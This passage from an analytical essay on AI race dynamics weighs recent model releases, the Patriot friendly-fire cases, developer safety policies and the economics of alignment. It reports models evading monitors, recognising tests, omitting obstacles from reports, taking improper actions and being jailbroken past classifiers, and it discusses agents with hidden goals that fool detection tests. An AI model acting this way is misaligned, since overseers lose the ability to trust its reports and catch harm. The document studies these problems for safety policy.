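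The managers knew about these flaws, and there is no sign that they wanted them, so this was a knowing release in the literal sense. Whether it was reckless depends on how much harm the flaws could do and what people would have used instead. An agent that doesn't mention a missing file can waste an afternoon or put a wrong figure in a report. If OpenAI had held the model back, its customers would mostly have kept using GPT-6 Astra, which mentioned obstacles more often but also took more improper actions. It's hard to call releasing the new model a substantial and unjustified risk.

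Evading monitors is more worrying, even though it harms nobody directly. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 99% of the attempts. If the agent gets better at evasion and the monitor catches only 90%, ten times as many attempts succeed, although the agent makes no more of them. The severity assigned to a flaw like this should depend on the worst behaviour it could hide.

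How much it hides is unclear. OpenAI reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, but largely in tests where researchers had told the model to evade the monitors. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out the tension between these findings, since a model can behave better in alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor.

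On the public evidence, OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra was knowing but not reckless, and it would be a mistake to call it a human failure. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and Google, but competition would matter as an excuse only if the release needed excusing. The testing is the weakest part of the case for this classification. The system card makes the release look reasonable, but it also reports that the model recognises tests more often. The model may therefore behave better in tests than at work, which is a reason to discount some of the card's reassuring results. If outside researchers found that the model took many more improper actions in real use, OpenAI could not claim that it had no warning.

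A release therefore counts as reckless only if it has a flaw that could plausibly lead to serious harm. The release must also make that harm substantially more likely than it would be if people used what was already available, without a benefit large enough to justify the added risk.

### Anthropic's restraint with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. In testing, Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain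 critical software.

Anthropic worried mainly that a model which does what people ask would also do it for criminals, not that the model was misaligned. In a separate risk report, it described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model it had released, though the model could still take concerning actions to get around obstacles. If Anthropic had released it to everyone and a hacker had used it to shut down a hospital, the attack would have been misuse, and the defect would have been the lack of safeguards good enough to stop the hacker.

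Two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It had added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", so it set the classifiers to flag many harmless requests too. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic admitted that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

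Anthropic therefore knew that somebody might eventually break its safeguards, and released Fable 5 anyway. This looks like a justified risk, because the company had spent the two months addressing the danger that had made it hold back, and had accepted a worse product to do so. Its managers would still have some responsibility if an attacker got through. A later deliberate act often breaks the chain of causation, but that is a poor defence for a developer whose safeguards exist to stop that act.

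The US government was less satisfied, and on June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that other public models could find the same flaws, and that because no developer can block every jailbreak, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by the leading companies.

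The first argument is much stronger, because if an attacker could have got identical help elsewhere, this jailbreak made little difference to safety. The second only shows that the weakness is common, and a common weakness can still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could write the same demonstration. The company also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

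The case shows that a company in a competitive market can hold back its best model, but it is less clear that a company that was behind would do the same. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5 as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested. In the race models discussed earlier, a leader who is far enough ahead plays safe out of self-interest, so those models would predict Anthropic's behaviour. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed a model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in the year because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

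Anthropic's restraint was also incomplete, since the partners were using Mythos Preview and the company was charging for it. Much of the evidence that the safeguards worked comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in putting Fable 5 back on sale. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. An independent account of those tests would make the verdict much firmer.

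### The Patriot missile in 2003

The Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down, is a good test of how far a war excuses the use of a faulty system, because two official inquiries examined what went wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members. On April 2, another battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting it, but nobody was hurt.

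The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes of the Tornado's loss. The Patriot's computer mistook the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars. Its criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had limited information about what was in the sky. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

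A different classification rule, a working signal or a decision to hold fire would have saved the Tornado's crew. Like the software on the 737 MAX, the Patriot was too simple to have aims, so it was not misaligned in the way Firm A's agent is. It made a mistake, and nobody on the American side wanted the result.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its report *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the system's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly. This was no surprise, because it had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also criticised the system's largely automatic way of operating, which suited a heavy missile attack but not conditions with many friendly aircraft in the air. With about 41,000 coalition flights, Patriot units had millions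 of opportunities to make a mistake, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

The war is a fairly good defence of using the Patriot at all. Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at coalition forces, and the board judged that the Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably the ninth. Withdrawing it could have led to many more than three deaths. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado also had a strong excuse, since they believed a missile was coming towards them.

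But the war doesn't explain why the army had left the identification problem alone for years, because the exercises took place in peacetime, when no enemy was forcing anyone to hurry. The human failure was therefore that the army neither repaired a known fault nor changed how crews used the system, and most of that failure happened before the invasion. Commanders had another chance to address the problem after the Tornado was lost. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), they kept launchers on standby as a precaution. On April 2, a battery received false signs of a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired automatically.

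It is uncertain whether this failure was reckless or negligent. The exercise results prove that people in the army knew about the fault, but not that anyone with the power to fix it understood that it could kill friendly pilots and decided to accept the risk. In a large organisation, a known problem can go unfixed for years because everybody thinks someone else is responsible for it.

### Policies that decide in advance

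Anthropic's restraint with Mythos Preview was voluntary. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's own safety policy did not require it. Some developers have written policies that set out in advance how they will handle a dangerous model, including what they will do if a rival is less careful. An investigator can use these policies to learn what a company intended before it had a particular product to sell.

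OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. When it published the framework, OpenAI said it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the danger had really changed, publicly admitting the adjustment, and judging that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

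OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards achieve less once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. This is sensible for some dangers and wrong for others. If terrorists might ask for help with a weapon, they can already ask the rival's model, and OpenAI's might add almost nothing to the risk. But if each model might pursue an unwanted goal of its own, the world faces both risks, as it would with Firm A and its rival, even if OpenAI's model is the safer one. The condition about overall risk should rule out the second case, if the company applies it honestly. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, when it has most to gain from deciding that the condition is met.

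Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy, summarised in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took this to mean that Anthropic would stop building systems if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them. But since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a careless rival had already created a serious danger.

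Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the pledge with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, which it recommends but doesn't promise to do alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of those recommendations were previously unilateral commitments. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes a new clause under which Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

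The clause's effect on Firm A, which is two months ahead of its rival and needs six months to repair its agent, is fairly clear. Under the old pledge, leaving the footnote aside, it would have had to wait all six months. Under the new clause, it would have to wait only while it considered its lead significant, which would be two months at most and perhaps no time at all. So the clause restrains a firm most when the firm has the least to lose by waiting, and it stops applying when a rival gets close, which is when managers are most tempted to gamble.

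Anthropic's explanation is that the total risk depends on every developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later revision, argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Some of the policy's commitments apply when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. A player in a stag hunt would behave the same way, waiting only if the others wait.

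Executives were blunter. One told TIME, according to Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the situation they now cite. He told Axios that they had stalled any broad regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. This is the argument about joining a violent gang from the discussion of duress. It has some force against the industry as a whole, but is harder to apply to a single company without examining what that company lobbied for. Anthropic's policy does call for outside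 bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, and describes this as probably the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

I think Anthropic is right that a pause by one developer may achieve little, and that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is worth less than a modest one it will keep. But neither point shows that releasing its own system would reduce the risk, and a company is poorly placed to judge impartially the benefit of staying in the race to do safety research.

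These clauses also change how an investigator should classify a disaster. If Firm A had adopted one and then relied on it, the release would plainly be knowing. Its managers could not claim that events had surprised them, since they would have described the risk in writing months earlier. Whether the release was also reckless would depend on whether they had met the clause's conditions. A clause like OpenAI's, which requires a public announcement, would at least produce a dated document to check. Anthropic's clause depends on what the company believes about its lead, which outsiders can compare with published benchmarks but can't easily disprove.

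### The lawsuit against five developers

On November 12, 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI models. According to the Claims Journal article *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX. The groups are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. No ruling had been reported by early December.

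Those warnings would make it very awkward for any of the five to call a catastrophe unforeseeable, but to find a company reckless about a particular model, a court would need something closer to Firm A's test report. If candid warnings lead to lawsuits, executives also have a reason to stop giving them, and the public could then know less about the risks developers are taking.

The choice of defendants is more promising than the choice of evidence. An order against Anthropic alone would restrain one company while its competitors carried on, which Kaplan said would help nobody. An order against all five would remove much of each company's excuse, since none could claim that the other four would overtake it. The companies could still point to rivals in China or elsewhere that the order didn't bind, but they would have to show how close those rivals were.

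## Deciding how much weight to give technical alignment

The lawsuit against the five developers would make them wait. A researcher who found a faster way to make agents safe might prevent the same disaster without a long wait. Funders and governments have to decide how much effort to put into each approach, and they can't do that just by finding out whether reckless managers or a faulty agent would be to blame.

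### Reducing the tax or paying it

Both approaches deal with the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system works as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to release the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, an aligned system is useless, so people must either use an unaligned one or do without.

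Most real cases probably fall in between, and Christiano proposes two responses to them. Researchers can reduce the tax by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making others easier to align. Alternatively, developers can accept the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* divides the second response into persuading individual developers to accept the tax and helping groups of developers to do so together.

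Suppose ten firms have each built an unsafe agent, and making an agent safe takes six months. One firm will accept no delay for safety, another will accept at most one month, another two, and so on up to nine. The six firms that won't accept a six-month delay release unsafe agents, and the other four wait.

| What changes | Months needed for safety | Months the firms will accept | Unsafe releases |
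|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 to 9 | 6 |
| Research shortens the work | 2 | 0 to 9 | 2 |
| Rules add four months of patience | 6 | 4 to 13 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 4 to 13 | 0 |

If each unsafe release independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 5.9% with neither change, 2% with either one alone, and zero with both.

All six firms know that their agents are unsafe, so any disaster would be a human failure, but the agents are also misaligned. Research would prevent four of the six releases even if managers were no more careful, and rules would prevent the same four even if the agents did not improve. Someone who thinks that human failures need legal remedies and misalignment needs technical ones would overlook one of these two options, however they classified the problem.

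The better choice depends on what each change costs and whether anyone can achieve it. In this example, shortening the safety work by a month does as much good as adding a month of patience, and any combination that adds up to six months stops every unsafe release. Suppose the research to cut the first month costs $1 billion, the second $2 billion, the third $3 billion and so on, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each month of patience added by rules costs society $3 billion in enforcement and delayed products. Research alone would then cost $21 billion and rules alone $18 billion, but three months of each would cost $15 billion. If no legislature would pass the rules, research would be the better choice even at $21 billion.

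How long Firm A will wait depends on its finances. Suppose waiting costs it almost nothing for the two months until its rival launches, and $500 million for each month after that. Waiting avoids an expected loss of about $1 billion, so the firm will accept a delay of up to four months, which is less than the six months the work takes. If research shortened the work to three months, the firm would wait. It would also wait if a court could make it pay $250 billion for a disaster instead of $100 billion, because its expected loss would rise to $2.5 billion and it would accept a delay of up to seven months.

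### Three cases where a lever fails

The example assumes that engineers know how to make the agents safe. If nobody does, a firm that waits nine months will still have the same unsafe agent. Only research can produce a safe version, but it may take decades, and until then somebody has to keep the unsafe agents out of use. Extra patience helps little unless it lasts as long as the research, so a ban or a binding agreement would suit this case better than a fine.

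A second difficulty is that a firm may accept no delay at all. Such a firm would release an unsafe agent even if research cut the time needed to make it safe to a week. Research can change its decision only by making a safe agent just as quick to build and just as good. Fines may not work either if the firm is close to bankruptcy and couldn't pay them. Requiring a regulator to approve each agent before release, as drug regulators approve medicines, could work even on a firm that won't accept delay, provided the regulator can stop a firm that ignores it.

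A firm may also not believe there is a risk. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that AI developers differ from other people more in how dangerous they think AI is than in what they want. If so, liability would deter firms less than the Firm A calculation suggests. A firm that puts the chance of disaster at zero expects to pay nothing, whether a court could charge it $100 billion or $250 billion. It would adopt a safety measure that cost nothing or also improved the product, but it wouldn't wait six months to remove a danger it doesn't believe in. Better evidence might convince it that the risk is real, and required approval would hold it back even if it remained unconvinced.

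### How much risk is at stake

If reckless releases made up a tiny share of the danger from AI, it would hardly matter how well rules prevented them. The available estimates give some idea of the total danger, but not of how much comes from reckless releases.

Joseph Carlsmith made one of the best-known estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe in his 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

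| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands its strategic situation, and can afford to | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to release | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
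| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the first looks much too low because AI has advanced far faster than most people expected in 2021. Raising that figure alone to 100% would bring the total to about 8%.

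The third premise is largely about the alignment tax. Research that halved its probability would cut the total from 5.1% to 2.6%. Better release decisions that halved the fourth premise's probability would have the same effect, so the estimate gives no reason to prefer either. The estimate also has no separate premise about what developers know, so the 65% in the fourth row covers both managers who gamble and managers whose system deceived them.

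*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a much newer estimate. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study had 272 participants and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparably bad for rights or democracy. They answered first for a future with no new measures against AI risks, and then for one in which governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

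With no new measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, which includes races to release unsafe systems, at 16.6% on average. They gave a similar figure, between 14% and 17%, for governance failure, meaning regulation and oversight that don't keep up with AI. With pragmatic measures, the figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and the figure for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes fell by about 8 percentage points, to 9%.

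Taken at face value, the figures show that racing and misalignment are about equally dangerous, and that sensible measures would reduce the danger from racing slightly more. But the two categories overlap, and Firm A's disaster would belong in both. Adding the figures would count some disasters twice, and comparing them doesn't show how many disasters either cause would produce without the other. The two categories also had different raters, because experts answered only about subjects they knew.

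The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants study AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be unusually worried. Estimates for 2030 in forecasting tournaments were between 0.01% and 0.35%, though under a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

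The study also does not show how much of the improvement would come from engineers and how much from governments. It deliberately described the pragmatic measures only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones. One expert, explaining a rating for misalignment, attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress and to rules that would force developers to adopt basic internal security. That expert therefore expected much of the protection against misalignment disasters to come from governments.

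Another participant expected firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable", as car and chemical companies had done. That describes a knowing release, but it is one person's opinion, and none of the 24 categories separates such releases from honest mistakes. Researchers could separate them by asking experts to imagine that a released system had caused a catastrophe and to estimate the chance that the people who approved it had read a specific warning. They could also ask whether those people would have waited if the safety work had taken half as long. The second question would be more useful to a funder because the answers would show how often faster safety work would have changed the decision.

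### Companies already want AI that obeys

Some researchers think technical alignment deserves less attention because companies will pay for it anyway. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the accountability scheme that classifies Firm A's case as willful indifference, made an early version of this argument. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he scored research fields by how much they would help humanity survive and how neglected they were, and he described the scores as entirely subjective.

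Critch gave preference learning, which trains AI systems to work out what people want, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Its score for neglect fell from 5 in 2015 to 1 in 2020, and he expected it to reach 0 by 2030. He thought companies would use such research mainly to understand customers well enough to sell them things. A donor who funded it would be helping companies do slightly sooner what they would have done for profit.

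Critch is right that an agent which ignores its instructions is hard to sell. Companies have put much effort into making AI follow instructions, and a funder should ask whether a company would have paid for any given alignment project. But companies have a much weaker incentive to prevent disasters than to please customers. Removing the last 1% of risk from Firm A's agent is worth $1 billion to the firm and $51 billion to the world. So the firm would refuse to spend $2 billion on that work, although the world would get back 25 times as much. Alignment research that reduces the risk of disaster could therefore remain badly neglected even if research on obedience were not.

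Christiano replies to Critch that developers who give up some alignment for better performance would give up less of it if alignment reduced performance less. Critch also thinks alignment is needed. He has described the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which people can solve only by being good at both. The two disagree mainly about where an extra researcher would do the most good, and the answer can change as companies hire more alignment researchers of their own.

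### Safer systems and bolder releases

Drivers may drive a little faster when they wear seat belts. Economists call this risk compensation, and it usually cancels only part of the safety benefit. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which competition between AI developers can cancel all of the safety benefit. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains why.

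Developers in the model can accept more risk in return for better performance. A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance, but it also lets a developer gain on a rival with less added risk than before. Suppose the chance that an agent causes a disaster rises by 0.1 percentage points for every hour it may work unsupervised. A firm allows ten hours, so the risk is 1%. A breakthrough then halves the risk per hour. If rivals start to offer 20 hours and the firm does the same, the risk is back to 1%.

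This can't go on forever, because at some point better performance becomes impossible or too expensive. If no customer has a job that takes more than 12 hours, the firm will stop at 12, and the risk will fall to 0.6%. For a reckless firm that already allowed 12 hours, the breakthrough would halve the risk from 1.2% to 0.6%. So safety research may do the most good at the least careful firms, since they have already taken nearly all the risks that would help them compete. At more careful firms, only a large improvement is sure to make systems safer.

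In the dangerous valley, safety work leads a firm to release an agent it would otherwise have kept back. In Trager and colleagues' model, by contrast, firms compete in any case and use the safety gain to improve performance. Their model can also produce an overall increase in risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions. One is that the breakthrough works equally well for systems at every level of performance, and the other concerns exactly how performance determines the winner.

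Risk compensation would also weaken the result for the ten firms. After research cut the safety work to two months, the firms might build more ambitious agents that needed five. Five firms would then release unsafe agents, only one fewer than the original six.

The benefit of outsiders' safety work also depends on whether developers can respond to it. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a game in which a laboratory first chooses its own safety work and how capable to make its system, and outsiders then add more safety work. The laboratory can't respond, so all the outsiders' work counts. In reality, developers and outsiders keep reacting to each other. This suggests that a monitor outsiders add to a finished system will lose less of its benefit than a method they announce years in advance, which developers can plan around. But developers also need time to adopt new methods, so keeping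 them secret until the last moment would be a poor policy.

A limit on risk would deal with compensation more directly. If a regulator allowed at most a 0.5% chance of disaster, the firm in the example could offer at most five hours before the breakthrough and ten after it. The research would then make the agent twice as useful without making it more dangerous. The limit would also be less of a burden, so firms might resist it less.

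### The argument that safety makes the first disaster worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument, which doesn't depend on anyone behaving more boldly. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

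They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people, will certainly happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

It follows that they shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion implausible and present the argument for it as a puzzle, but they think the argument is surprisingly hard to refute. They consider three kinds of reply.

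Optimists expect safety to improve faster than AI becomes dangerous. That would require extremely reliable safety measures. If a failure now would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill 10 million, postponing the failure reduces expected deaths only if the safety measures also cut the chance of the later one below 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can achieve this, because every safety measure depends on fallible programmers, regulators or equipment, and because near-perfect safety requires precision, which destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger grew equally fast, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

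Other people hope to limit the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can bring back the dead, and that damage control faces the same difficulties as prevention. Still others suggest that a serious failure might teach developers more than a mild one, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. Cappelen and colleagues think that developers would learn too slowly and that nobody can be confident about the benefits.

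The first step is the weakest. Fallible people and equipment make some failures likely, but a failure that kills thousands isn't certain. The argument is also less relevant to Firm A because a disaster that costs the world $5.1 trillion is far worse than a climber's broken ankle, which teaches a lesson while doing little harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, their argument applies only until the climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal.

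Cappelen and colleagues also concede that some safety measures are like handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber avoid a fall and let her catch herself if she slips. For example, a monitor that can shut an agent down can stop small errors and also interrupt a large one. They warn more about research that makes AI seem safe enough to build something much more powerful. Their argument would apply equally to rules that made firms do safety work while their systems kept getting more capable, but not to rules that stopped capability from increasing. They mention bans on some research and limits on hardware as possible conclusions.

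### Aligned systems in the wrong hands

Alignment research could also replace one danger with another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think aligned AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse, and they explain how current methods might contribute. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to terrorists as well as to legitimate users. Training for harmlessness is supposed to prevent misuse, but users keep finding ways around it, and anyone who can train the model further can cheaply remove it. Constitutional AI, a similar method, replaces people's feedback with a model's, and its developers admitted that it could also make harmful systems easier to train.

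A fully misaligned agent would be a poor tool for a would-be dictator, because it wouldn't reliably carry out a long plan. Solving alignment would remove that obstacle, but alignment research may still not be harmful overall. If Firm A's agent has a 1% chance of causing a disaster by itself, aligning it reduces the total risk as long as this adds less than a 1% chance of an equally bad disaster through misuse. The balance could be worse for systems powerful enough to give one person control of a country, and better for systems closely watched by their developer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative, and they examined only a few methods.

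More practically, they think easing a race would reduce both dangers, because competition encourages carelessness about misuse as well as misalignment. Independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability and checks on customers' identities might also help with both. They see this as a substantial but not conclusive reason to give social measures more weight than narrow technical ones. Some technical work, such as research on robustness, could also make models harder to misuse without making them more obedient to criminals, because it aims to keep their behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs.

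The argument is weaker as a reason to prefer every social measure. A rule that makes firms wait for alignment work leads to the same aligned agents as research that speeds up the work, and criminals could misuse them in the same way. A funder who worries about misuse should therefore consider what a measure would make available to people, whether the measure is technical or social.

### Tests that change decisions

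Some technical research also helps get people to behave responsibly, so treating these as two separate kinds of work leaves it out. A good test, for example, can change what managers decide to do with an agent, even though it doesn't make the agent any safer.

In the earlier example, ten developers each had an agent with a 12% chance of causing a disaster, and only those who estimated the risk at below 10% released theirs. If a test convinced all ten that the true figure was 12%, they would all hold back out of self-interest, without any new law.

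A test can do the same for Firm A if the testers' 1% is the chance that the agent has a hidden goal, which would certainly lead to disaster. Suppose researchers develop a test that detects 95% of agents with such a goal and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

| Test result | How often it happens | Chance of disaster if released | What Firm A does | Expected result for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
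| Flagged | 1.9% | 49% | Keeps the agent in the laboratory | Zero |
| Clear | 98.1% | 0.05% | Releases the agent | Gains $7.4 billion |

Without the test, Firm A would release the agent, and the world would lose $41 billion on average. The test leads the firm to make the right choice after either result, even though its managers are just as selfish.

This works only because the test separates dangerous agents from safe ones. If the 1% instead means that the agent certainly has an unwanted goal but will probably never get the chance to act on it, more tests would only confirm what the managers already know. They would still expect to gain $9 billion by releasing it, so somebody would have to repair the agent or make the firm pay for more of the risk.

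Managers might also prefer not to run a test whose result a court could use against them, so regulators may have to require it. Even a strong warning doesn't always lead to action. The FAA had one about the 737 MAX and still let it keep flying.

Tests also help governments write rules and help rivals trust each other. Critch argues that technical research can help most by preparing for what governments will want to demand, because they can't easily require something that researchers have made no progress on. Two firms in a stag hunt also need tests to make an agreement work, because neither can check the other's promise to release only safe agents unless both accept some way of measuring safety.

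This depends on tests that models can't recognise. If agents with a hidden goal recognised Firm A's test often enough that it caught only half of them, a clear result would leave a 0.5% chance of disaster. The firm would still release the agent, and the world would lose about $16 billion on average. Research that raised the detection rate from 50% back to 95% would turn that loss into a gain without aligning any agents or changing any laws.
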